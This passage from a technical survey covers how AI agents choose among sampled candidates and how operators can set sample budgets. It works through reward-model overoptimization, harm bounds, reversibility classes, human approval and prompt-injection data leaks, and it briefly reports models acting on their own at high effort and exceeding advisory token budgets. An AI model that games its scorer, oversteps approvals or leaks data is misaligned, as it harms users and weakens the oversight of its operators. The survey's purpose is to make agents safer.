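All of these results measure success by the reward model's own score. The rule compares that score with the cost of sampling, without accounting for whether a higher score still means a better answer. Later, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) likewise describes the choice of n as a tradeoff between expected reward and generation cost.

In the earlier example, quality rises with the score but collapses in the top 5%. We now assume that the score is the percentile itself and that the agent knows the distribution, so it uses exactly the right threshold.

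| Cost of a sample | Threshold | Average number of samples | Quality with stopping | Quality with that number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.609 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.613 | 0.600 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.485 | 0.527 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.401 |

As samples get cheaper, the rule raises the threshold, and quality falls from 0.641 to 0.200, even though the agent keeps improving by the rule's own measure. A price cut from the model's provider could therefore make this agent worse.

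Stopping can also do more damage than best-of-n for the same compute, because it uses samples more efficiently to get a high score. With an average of m samples, the agent picks at random from the top 1/m of scores, which gives a divergence of log m. For an average of ten samples, that is 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. An operator with a divergence budget of 2 nats could allow 19 candidates under best-of-n, but an average of only 7.4 under this rule.

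A hard cap solves most of this problem, though it has to be chosen using labelled data. If the agent stops at the threshold or at the cap, whichever comes first, it never picks a higher-scoring candidate than best-of-n would have picked at the cap. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 with a cap of three samples gives a quality of 0.627 from 2.4 samples on average, slightly better than the 0.616 from always drawing three.

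One study did measure how often an agent that stops sampling early returns the correct answer. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a second language model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, and scored each answer by the probability this model gave to the original reasoning. The agent returns the first answer that scores above a fixed threshold. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, it was right 96.2% of the time with about four samples and 96.9% with all 32. On GSM8K, the figures were 75.2% and 76.5%. Both tests left out problems on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong.

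Early stopping kept almost all of the scorer's accuracy on both Countdown and GSM8K, but the scorer was much more useful on Countdown. With 32 samples, a majority vote was right 75.3% of the time on Countdown and 75.4% on GSM8K. The trained scorer improved on the vote by only about one percentage point on GSM8K. When correct answers were in the minority, the scorer found one 92.9% of the time on Countdown and 38.3% on GSM8K. An operator can expect a stopping rule to reduce the compute needed to use a good scorer, but not to make a poor scorer more accurate.

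### Judging the scorer from the shape of its scores

Some methods try to use the scores themselves to estimate how far to trust them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* turns its crossover formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The agent fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents the correct answers, and estimates the number of samples, n, at which wrong answers start to outscore correct ones. It stops at that n if the scores in the supposedly wrong group are more spread out.

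This works only if correct and wrong answers fall into two groups by score, with the correct ones higher. If the scorer overrates a particular kind of wrong answer, those answers may form the top group, and the rule will count them as correct. The fit also has five unknowns (two averages, two spreads and the share of answers in one group), too many to estimate from eight or sixteen scores.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust how hard the agent selects instead of how many candidates it draws. Their method moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the gentler, linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism:

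1. Draw all N candidates and rescale the scores so that the highest possible score is 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K about √N.
3. Compute κ, the average of log[(1 − s*)/(1 − s)] over those K scores, where s* is the next score below them. This is the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how a distribution behaves at its extreme.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant the operator chooses.
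5. Pick a candidate at random with weight [1 + (α − 1)s/T]^(1/(α − 1)), where T is a temperature.

The weights are exponential in the score when α is close to 1 and linear when α is 2. With T = 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.5 times as likely when α is 1.5, and 1.7 times as likely when α is 2.

A large κ means that many candidates score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but in the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied, a few scores are enormous. Hsu and colleagues argue from a bound on lost quality that when high scores are common, selecting harder gains little and the scorer's errors matter more. Gentle selection would mostly miss high scores when they are rare.

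The experiments used GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, with three small base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell under best-of-n and soft best-of-n. The linear rule avoided the fall but soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails also avoided the fall and reached higher accuracy than the linear rule. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, where scores from another reward model were treated as the true quality.

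These results don't establish that κ identifies the tasks on which the scorer is unreliable. In the main experiments, κ₀ was the median κ across prompts, so half the prompts got an α above 1.5 however good the scorer was. The main comparison was also with the two extremes rather than a fixed α in between, so some of the benefit may come from using a moderate setting everywhere. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples, which is a further problem for a deployed agent. With 16 candidates, the estimate depends on the five highest scores.

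Gui and colleagues found more discouraging evidence. Across their 65 task–scorer pairings, the spread of the top scores was a poor guide to where a cap would help, with an AUC of 0.355 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.589). The interval includes 0.5, the value for guessing, so the spread may be no worse than guessing, but it is clearly far less informative than labels. They couldn't test Best-of-Tails because their data lacked the known maximum score it needs for rescaling. They also compared whole pairings, whereas Best-of-Tails adjusts to each prompt.

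There is a general reason to expect the same difficulty, though. Two scorers can assign the same 16 scores to a set of patches in different orders, so that the top four patches are correct under one scorer and wrong under the other. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Score shape can help only if bad scorers tend to produce a different shape from good ones, and an operator needs labelled data to find out whether they do.

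### Marking down unusual candidates

*Caution*, the method that Yu and colleagues propose in the paper that recorded the large falls on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, uses more than the scores. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, so its ratings are least reliable on answers unlike those. Caution subtracts a penalty from the score of each unusual answer:

1. Collect a set of typical answers by running the base policy on training prompts. They need no quality labels.
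2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer, taken from one of its middle layers.
3. At run time, compute the predictor's squared error on each new candidate. The error is small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

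The penalty takes about as much computation as the scoring. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, caution penalizes each candidate separately, so a familiar answer with a high score can still easily be chosen. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows roughly as √(log n), where n is the number of samples.

They tested it with 512 samples per problem, using a predictor trained only on GSM8K.

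| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, including the two whose problems the predictor had never seen. But picking the most typical of the 512 answers, regardless of score, did nearly as well as the combined method on GSM8K and better on the other two (last column). This suggests that much of the gain came from favoring typical answers. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so poor that the best policy was to ignore it. It is unclear how much the penalty would help with a good reward model.

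The strength of the penalty also matters. Yu and colleagues varied its weight in the combined score from 0 to 1. On GSM8K with 512 samples, a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while weights from 0.6 to 1 all gave about 80% or 81%. A wide range of weights therefore works well, but an operator still needs some labelled tasks to find it. The penalty reduces the harm from an oversized budget but does not eliminate it, since accuracy on GSM8K still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

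On a hard task, the base policy may rarely produce the only correct solution. Caution would then lower that solution's score but barely penalize a mistake that the base policy makes all the time. The method also needs access to the scorer's internal representation, so it can't be used with unit tests, which are common scorers for coding agents, or with closed models available only through an API.

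### A bar that rises with each trial

Statisticians can also allow for selection by raising the score they require of the best candidate as more candidates are tried. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built this rule into a language-model agent that searches for stock-trading strategies. The agent proposes a strategy, tests it on past prices, and uses the result to revise its next proposal. Each strategy's score is its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns.

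After N trials, the bar is

B = (standard deviation of the scores so far) × K(N),

where K(N) is approximately the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.57 for 10 trials and 2.53 for 100. The bar estimates how high the best score would be through luck alone. In the version that stops early, the search ends once the bar has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row.

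On all three runs with GPT-4.1, the search stopped after 8 or 9 trials instead of about 103, and cost roughly $0.10 instead of $1.80. The selected strategies' Sharpe ratios on later prices had 95% confidence intervals that overlapped with those from full searches. This is weak evidence that stopping early is harmless, because the intervals typically extended 0.9 either side of the estimate, which is a lot for a Sharpe ratio, and all of them included zero. There may have been no good strategy for the shorter searches to miss. Gençay notes that the experiment contained no strategy known to work, so it can't measure how often the rule would stop a search too soon.

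The bar can also fall when it should rise, because a new candidate with an average score reduces the standard deviation by more than it increases K(N). At 30 trials, one such candidate lowers the bar by about 1.2%. Gençay added 30 near-duplicates to recorded searches and found that the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the bar only to rise prevented it. The same problem affects agents that sample repeatedly from one model, since many of their candidates are nearly identical. In Gençay's searches, about a hundred strategies amounted to six to eight independent ones.

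The rule would need changes before it could set a budget for best-of-n, because it treats all the variation among scores as luck. This is sensible for trading strategies, most of which don't work. With an accurate scorer, though, some patches score higher because they are better, so the best of 16 would often fall below the rule's threshold even when it was the right one to submit. And if a scorer consistently overrates one kind of wrong answer, a single example can easily pass the threshold, because the error isn't due to luck.

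### When a provider charges per sample

A stopping rule saves money only if whoever runs it follows it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that a provider who charges per sample can keep sampling past the honest stopping point without the customer noticing, even when the customer can inspect every sample. The main results are for majority voting, and the paper extends them to best-of-n. In simulations on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the median number of unnecessary answers per question was between 3 and 5, but the average was between 70 and 101 because a few questions had hundreds or thousands.

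With best-of-n, the extra samples can also push selection past the peak budget. An operator can avoid this by running the sampling loop in its own software, which requests candidates one at a time and enforces the cap.

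## How should budgets depend on stakes and on whether actions can be undone?

The peak budget treats all failures as equally bad. But a useless patch wastes a few minutes, while deleting a customer database can cost more than hundreds of successful tasks earn. An operator can allow for such losses by subtracting them from quality, by assuming the worst about the scorer, or by testing the agent for harm before raising its cap. For each method, the operator has to estimate how bad a mistake would be, which depends largely on whether anyone can undo it.

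### Subtracting the expected loss

Let h(n) be the probability that best-of-n causes a particular harm, and let L be the loss when it does, measured in completed tasks. If a completed task is worth $50 and the harm costs $2,500, L is 50. The operator then picks the n that maximizes

V(n) − L × h(n).

In the earlier worked example, where quality collapses in the top 5% of scores, held-out quality was 0.571 with one sample, 0.609 with two and 0.616 with three. Suppose each sample adds about 0.001 to the chance of harm.

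| Loss from one harm (in completed tasks) | Net value, n = 1 | Net value, n = 2 | Net value, n = 3 | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.466 | 1 |

The third sample raises quality by only 0.007, so a loss of about seven tasks is enough to rule it out. The second raises quality by just under 0.04, so ruling it out takes a loss of just under 40 tasks. If the loss is above about 570 tasks, the net value is negative even with one sample, so no sample budget makes the action worthwhile. The agent then needs a safer way to do the job or a person to check it.

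Stakes change the best cap only if the chance of harm, h(n), changes with n. An operator can compute h(n) from the same labelled pool as V(n) by marking each candidate as harmful or harmless. If harmful candidates tend to get the highest scores, h rises with n. If the score is unrelated to the harm, h stays at the base policy's rate and the best cap is the same at any stakes. If harmful candidates get low scores, h falls, so higher stakes justify more samples.

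This rule suits losses that are common enough to measure, such as refunds or broken builds. A pool of 500 tasks may contain no example of a rare disaster. The operator would then multiply an unknown probability by a rough guess at the size of the loss.

### Assuming the worst about the scorer

An agent can't choose a harmful candidate that it never drew. If the base policy produces one with probability p, the chance that best-of-n selects one is therefore at most

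1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

This limit holds even if the scorer ranks every harmful candidate first. It has the same form as the limit Gui and colleagues proved for defects in the top scores, with the share of harmful candidates replacing the share of defective scores. If one ordinary run in 10,000 is harmful and the operator will tolerate one harm in 1,000 tasks, the largest safe n is 10.

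Jessica Taylor derived a similar limit for agents called *quantilizers*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the motivating example of an agent that has no reason to avoid causing a crash because its only goal is to make money on the stock market. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm of any kind is at most 1/q times what it was, even if the operator didn't anticipate that harm.

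Best-of-n has the same property with n in place of 1/q, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely. If ordinary runs cause an average of $2 of damage, best-of-10 causes an average of at most $20. The stopping rule that accepts the first sample scoring above a known threshold is an exact quantilizer. If it draws m samples on average, it multiplies average harm by at most m.

An operator can also draw many candidates without loosening the limit. If the agent draws N candidates and picks at random from the k with the highest scores, harm grows by a factor of at most N/k. With 64 parallel runs and a random pick from the top seven, the factor is 9.1, about the same as for best-of-9. The average pick is at the 94th percentile of scores, up from the 90th for best-of-9. The extra runs raise the average score at about the same worst-case risk, although a higher score is only useful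 if the scorer is good.

### Why a KL limit doesn't control rare harms

A limit on average KL divergence protects much less than a sample budget. Suppose again that one ordinary run in 10,000 is harmful. Raising that probability to 15.5% multiplies it by about 1,550, and the natural logarithm of 1,550 is 7.35. But only 15.5% of outputs contribute this value to the average, so the divergence is just 1 nat. Best-of-6 has almost the same divergence, 0.96 nats, but selects a harmful candidate at most 0.06% of the time.

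| What the operator limits | Limit | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | 1 nat | 15.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2.27 (the value for best-of-6) | 1.5% |
| Largest factor by which any output's probability can grow | 6 (the value for best-of-6) | 0.06% |

If the scorer gives harmful candidates extreme scores, even an agent that uses softer selection can select them more often. With 64 candidates and soft best-of-n at 1 nat, it can select a harmful one up to 0.64% of the time, ten times the maximum for best-of-6. To control rare harm, the operator should limit the largest factor by which selection can multiply an output's probability, which is n for best-of-n.

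For an agent that selects at every step, the calculation depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause harm. Suppose one is enough, and the base policy takes such an action with probability at most one in a million in any situation. Choosing among four candidates at each of 50 steps then causes harm in at most 50 × 4 = 200 runs per million. But if the harm requires three particular actions, and the scorer ranks each of them above the alternatives, selection can make the combination 4³ = 64 times as likely.

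The np bound stays valid when the operator retrains or replaces the scorer, because it holds even for the worst possible scorer. A new model, prompt or kind of task can change p, so the operator has to estimate p again. The main drawback is that the bound is conservative. A scorer that ranked every harmful candidate above the harmless ones would be very unusual, and most operators will give up some quality to guard against it.

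### Certifying a cap with test runs

Both methods so far need a probability of harm. If harm is rare, a small pool will probably contain no example of it, and the operator has to ask how high the rate could be anyway. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for choosing a setting with a guaranteed limit on such a rate. Applied to sample budgets, it goes like this:

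1. Choose a tolerated harm rate α, and list the caps to test in order, starting with the one that seems safest. For example, test 1, 2, 4 and 8. Fix the order before looking at the results.
2. For each cap, run best-of-n on m test tasks and count the harmful winners.
3. For each cap, compute a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing so few harms if the true rate were above α.
4. Go through the caps in order, certifying each one with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and stop at the first that fails.

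With probability at least 95%, every certified cap has a harm rate of at most α, so the operator can use the same data to pick the certified cap with the best quality. The guarantee holds even if harm doesn't rise steadily with n, but it requires test tasks drawn independently from the same distribution as deployment tasks. Running 300 tasks ten times each therefore doesn't count as 3,000 tasks.

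If none of the m tasks ends in harm, the p-value is (1 − α)ᵐ, which falls to 0.05 when α is about 3/m (the rule of three). Zero harms in 300 tasks therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks with no harm, or about 4,700 with one harm, using an exact binomial test. At that certified rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month could still cause ten harms a month. If each would be a disaster, the operator might want a rate of one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 harm-free test tasks to certify.

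Certification requires fewer labels than runs, because only the winner at each cap needs a label. Among ten candidates in random order, the leader changes about twice, so checking every cap from 1 to 10 takes an average of 2.9 labels per task instead of 10. Certifying caps up to 10 at a harm rate below one in 1,000 would take about 30,000 runs but fewer than 9,000 labels. The operator could instead use 30,000 single runs on separate tasks to show that the base policy's harm rate is below one in 10,000, and then apply the np bound. This requires labelling every run, but the result holds for any scorer, whereas a certificate based on winners holds only for the scorer that chose them.

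*Conformal risk control* needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, the operator takes the largest cap for which

(number of harms + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α.

With α at one in 1,000, this takes 999 tasks without harm. The chance of harm on the next task is then guaranteed to be at most α, averaged over all the test sets the operator might have drawn. Because this is an average, an unlucky test set can still produce a cap whose chance of harm is well above α, whereas *Learn then Test* makes it unlikely that the chosen cap breaks the limit.

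The assumptions are also stricter. The test tasks and the next task must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must have an upper limit, and it must never fall on any task as the cap rises. Best-of-n breaks this last condition, because a harmful candidate can score highest among three candidates and then lose to a harmless fourth. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the harm rate can then exceed the target by almost any amount. They fix this by counting a task as harmful at a given cap if the winner was harmful at that cap or any smaller one. The theorem also requires a setting that is harmless on every task, so an agent's settings must include a cap of 0, where it hands the task to a person.

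Recent work relaxes the requirement that the loss be monotone. *Learn then Test* doesn't need it, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with stability, which roughly means that removing one test task barely affects the choice of cap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees when there are many more test tasks than settings, such as 1,000 tasks and eight caps. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) handles data that isn't exchangeable but still requires monotone losses.

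No version covers an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or email, because attackers don't pick their targets at random from the test distribution.

### How the ability to undo an action changes the loss

An operator who can't test enough runs to rule out a disaster can instead reduce the harm from mistakes. Suppose that deleting the wrong records loses the value of 500 completed tasks if the records can't be recovered. If restoring a backup takes one task's worth of work and succeeds 99% of the time, the expected loss is 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6 tasks, and the best cap in the worked example is three samples. If the backup works only 95% of the time, the expected loss is 26 tasks and the best cap is two. Without a backup, the best cap is one.

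Recovery matters even more for agents that choose among whole runs, because every run must finish before the scorer can rank it. If the runs act on live systems, 16 attempts to book a flight can buy 16 tickets. If each of n independent runs has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, however good the scorer is. Whole-run selection therefore needs a sandbox, a copy of the environment in which nothing affects the outside world until the agent submits the winner. Coding agents usually work this way, since only the chosen patch reaches the real code. Selecting among proposed actions at each step avoids the problem because the rejected actions never run.

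Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agent actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. An agent can delete a file that it has just created.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions include settled payments and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

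Zhai and colleagues rate each task by the share of the agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, which an operator can calculate before the agent starts. This share is a poor basis for a budget because it doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine idempotent or reversible tools and one that makes payments scores 0.9 whether it makes one payment or twenty. They also suggest leaving irreversible steps until late in the task, which is more useful because the agent can draw many samples while it drafts and tests, and fewer for the small number of irreversible steps.

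### Five classes and what they could mean for sampling

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale. It treats an action as fully restorable only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. By this standard, a message that someone has already read is not fully restorable, even if there is a backup. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi place messages to outsiders in the worst class. The first view is reasonable for an email with a wrong meeting time, but not for one that leaks a customer's medical records.

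Each of their classes has a default policy. Their scheme doesn't cover sampling, so the last column of the table extends it with the sample budget that would follow from the rules above.

| Class | Example | Default policy | Matching sample budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Reading a file | Act | Peak budget |
| R1: restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify | Expected-loss rule, with the cost of restoring |
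| R2: compensable | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Expected-loss rule, with the cost of compensation |
| R3: hard to recover | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time | np bound, plus approval |
| R4: irreversible | Sending a message outside the company | Never act without explicit authorization | np bound, plus approval |

The "pre-approved budget" for R2 is an amount the agent may spend on putting things right, not a number of candidates.

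The candidates for a single step may include both reversible and irreversible actions. For example, three might read a log while the fourth deletes it. One solution is to draw 16 candidates but let an irreversible one win only if it was among the first two. A harmful irreversible action then wins with probability at most 2p, and reversible actions still benefit from all 16 draws. The 2p limit follows from the np bound, but there seem to be no published tests of this rule.

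Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. About 62% of the tools have no effect on the outside world, so an operator wouldn't need tight limits for them. The other 203 do have an effect, and 115 of them take actions that can't be undone.

These labels are drafts, and the evidence suggests that people will often disagree about them. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. MCP lets developers attach hints about whether a tool is read-only or destructive. Converting those hints to classes gave a different class from the draft for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, an agent following the hints could have acted without the approval that the draft class requires.

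An undo command can also fail to restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An operator should test the recovery procedure on the actual system before using it to justify a larger budget.

### Sequences that nobody can undo

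A sequence of actions can be irreversible even if each action could be undone on its own. For example, an agent can safely delete either a file or its only backup, but deleting both destroys the data. A scorer that rates one action at a time could give each deletion a high score for freeing disk space.

Undoing an agent's action can also erase other people's later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, the agent edited a document, a colleague edited a different paragraph, and someone then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. When the edits were in separate paragraphs, a merge procedure removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure stopped and left the decision to a person. The longer an agent runs before anyone checks it, the more later work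 may be at risk, so an action's class can get worse with time.

Actions that change nothing on their own can still leak data in combination. For example, an agent that looks up a customer record and then opens a web page can leak the record through the page's address. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some in which an attacker had planted instructions. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before any write. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it added nine requests for approval, to a total of 1,904. All 11 extra detections come from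 treating web visits as possible leaks, so the advantage may be smaller for other kinds of attack.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole sequence. A human expert first records which tools can undo which others, how completely, and at what cost. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. It scores each step from 0 to 1, uses the lowest score for the whole sequence, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. One irreversible step is therefore enough to block a sequence, but this rule doesn't by itself catch steps that are irreversible only in combination, such as deleting both an original and its backup. POLAR rebuilds its record of the environment at every turn, so it could detect that the backup is gone before the agent deletes the original. If the agent proposes both deletions at once, the tested version checks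 each against the state before either deletion, so it could miss the problem.

On simulated customer-service tasks, POLAR raised the average reward in eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline bookings, it raised the reward for four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points but lowered it for the two strongest. On retail tasks, it lowered the reward for five of the six. Kang and colleagues point out that reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. The POLAR score combines the expert's confidence with the cost of compensation, so it isn't a probability of recovery and doesn't translate directly into a sample budget.

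### What official guidance covers

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). They advise organizations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets and deletions of critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. For now, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

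The agencies warn that over-optimisation can drive agents to extreme or unsafe actions, but they don't suggest limiting how many candidates an agent may choose from. They mention best-of-n only as a way to test agents, because taking the best of several responses helps reveal the full range of what an agent can do.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also lists reversibility as a factor in risk. It recommends human checkpoints before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. One of its case studies comes closer to a budget based on stakes. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how practical human review was. The total decides both the agent's reasoning method and its freedom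 to act:

- For password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, the agent proposes a fix and the user confirms it.
- For problems such as failed connections between systems, about 30%, the agent works through a longer diagnosis, and an engineer has to approve its fix.
- For production deployments and security changes, the remaining 10%, the agent does nothing.

Neither the tiers nor the three research schemes set a number of candidates. Zhai and colleagues use reversibility to decide how far to roll back, Waghmare and Sufi use it to decide when to ask for approval, and Kang and colleagues use it to block actions. An operator could follow all of this guidance and still let the agent choose each proposal from 100 candidates.

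That would weaken the approvals too. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful proposals, one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and the tolerance is one in 1,000, the np bound would allow 100 samples instead of 10. But this assumes reviewers do equally well at every n. A scorer that favours persuasive proposals will send them the harmful candidates that look most convincing, so the share they catch may fall as n grows. An operator can test this by mixing known harmful proposals, chosen with the same n as in deployment, with the real ones. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how long they take, since fast, near-universal approval may mean they have stopped checking.

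### When higher stakes call for more candidates

A good scorer makes harm less likely as n grows, whereas all the rules that lower the budget assume that selection makes harm more likely, or at least might. If harmful candidates always rank below harmless ones, best-of-n causes harm only when all n candidates are harmful. This has probability pⁿ, where p is the chance that a single candidate is harmful. With p = 1%, two samples reduce the risk to one in 10,000 and three to one in a million. Gui and colleagues' result for Gaussian errors also supports drawing more samples, since average quality keeps rising with n. People also tend to check important work more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a human for those with high stakes.

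More candidates are especially useful when the check is strict and the agent has the option of doing nothing. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful, and the agent submits the first one that passes the check, or hands the task to a person if none passes.

| Check | Harmful candidates it passes | Harmless candidates it passes | Tasks with a submission, n = 1 | Tasks with a submission, n = 10 | Tasks with harm, n = 10 |
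|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 90% | 89% | nearly 100% | 0.056% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 97% | 0.003% |

The strict check is almost useless with one sample because it rejects most harmless candidates. With ten samples, the agent submits something on 97% of tasks and causes harm on about one task in 30,000. The np bound for the same agent is almost 10% because it allows for the worst possible check, so an operator who applied it would reject a very safe system.

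The result depends on the check making independent errors. If one in ten harmful candidates has a flaw that neither check can detect, then with ten samples the strict check lets harm through on 0.33% of tasks, about 100 times as often as before, and the lenient check on 0.16%. Both pass every candidate with the hidden flaw, but the strict check does worse because it rejects more of the harmless candidates that would otherwise have won. Adding more judges may not help, because Iyengar found that language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers.

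An operator can't use a general accuracy figure to tell these two situations apart, because the hidden flaw affects only one candidate in 1,000. The operator has to check the submissions themselves for harm. If 0.33% of submissions are harmful, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 900 test tasks. An operator who has done that testing has good reason to use more candidates for important tasks. Without that testing, the np bound is the safer choice for actions that can't be undone.

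## What budgets do operators get by default, and what do those settings control?

An operator who never measures a peak or estimates a harm rate usually runs the agent with the product's default budget. Most of these default settings limit tokens or turns, so they affect how much work the agent does rather than how many candidates a scorer chooses from. A few coding tools let users set the number of attempts.

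### Effort levels for Claude

The main control on Anthropic's Claude models is effort, a parameter the operator's software can send with each request. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The level affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning, tool calls and replies.

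*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the model learned during training how to behave at each effort level, and that it receives the level as an input alongside the prompt at run time. The level determines how thorough the model is before it treats a task as finished. In one illustration, the same prompt produced about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

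Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal and warns that a model at low effort will still think about a hard enough problem, so effort is not a cap. A separate parameter, max_tokens, sets the enforced limit and cuts off any response that reaches it. This limit applies to each request, and an agent makes many requests per task, so it doesn't cap the cost of a whole run.

On Claude Fable 5.2, raising effort to the high level yields most of the gain in quality, and the gains above that are uneven. Anthropic also warns that the max level can cause overthinking on some tasks. Quality can therefore stop rising with compute even when no scorer is involved.

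Effort changes the base policy from which an operator samples candidates, so a quality curve measured at medium effort may not hold at high effort. Anthropic's *Model configuration* reports that in tests on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the model at higher levels tested more edge cases and checked more of its work, but also made more choices on its own. The extra checking should improve each candidate, but the extra choices could raise p, the chance that one candidate is harmful, which the np bound multiplies by n.

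Higher effort may also add selection that sample budgets don't include. An agent that keeps revising a patch until its tests pass is selecting the patch by those tests, including their mistakes, even in a single attempt. This selection happens inside a run, so it is part of the base policy, and a labelled pool of complete runs will include its effects.

### Task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional token budget for a whole agent run, covering reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. Only the model can see a countdown of the tokens left, so it can pace itself and finish with a report instead of stopping mid-action. In June 2026, the feature was in beta on four models and didn't work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

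The smallest budget is 20,000 tokens. Like effort, a budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic suggests combining it with max_tokens if the operator needs a hard limit.

The recommended way to choose a budget is to run a representative sample of tasks with no budget and record the tokens each one uses. The operator starts at the 99th percentile, which only about one task in 100 would exceed, then tests higher and lower values. If the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may decline the task, do only part of it or stop early.

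This procedure measures only how much work the tasks take, so the operator still has to label results at several budgets to find out whether a smaller budget lowers quality. If the agent draws several candidates, the labelled pool needs the same task budget as deployment, because runs that stopped early would make the base policy look worse than it is.

### Turn limits and reasoning effort at OpenAI

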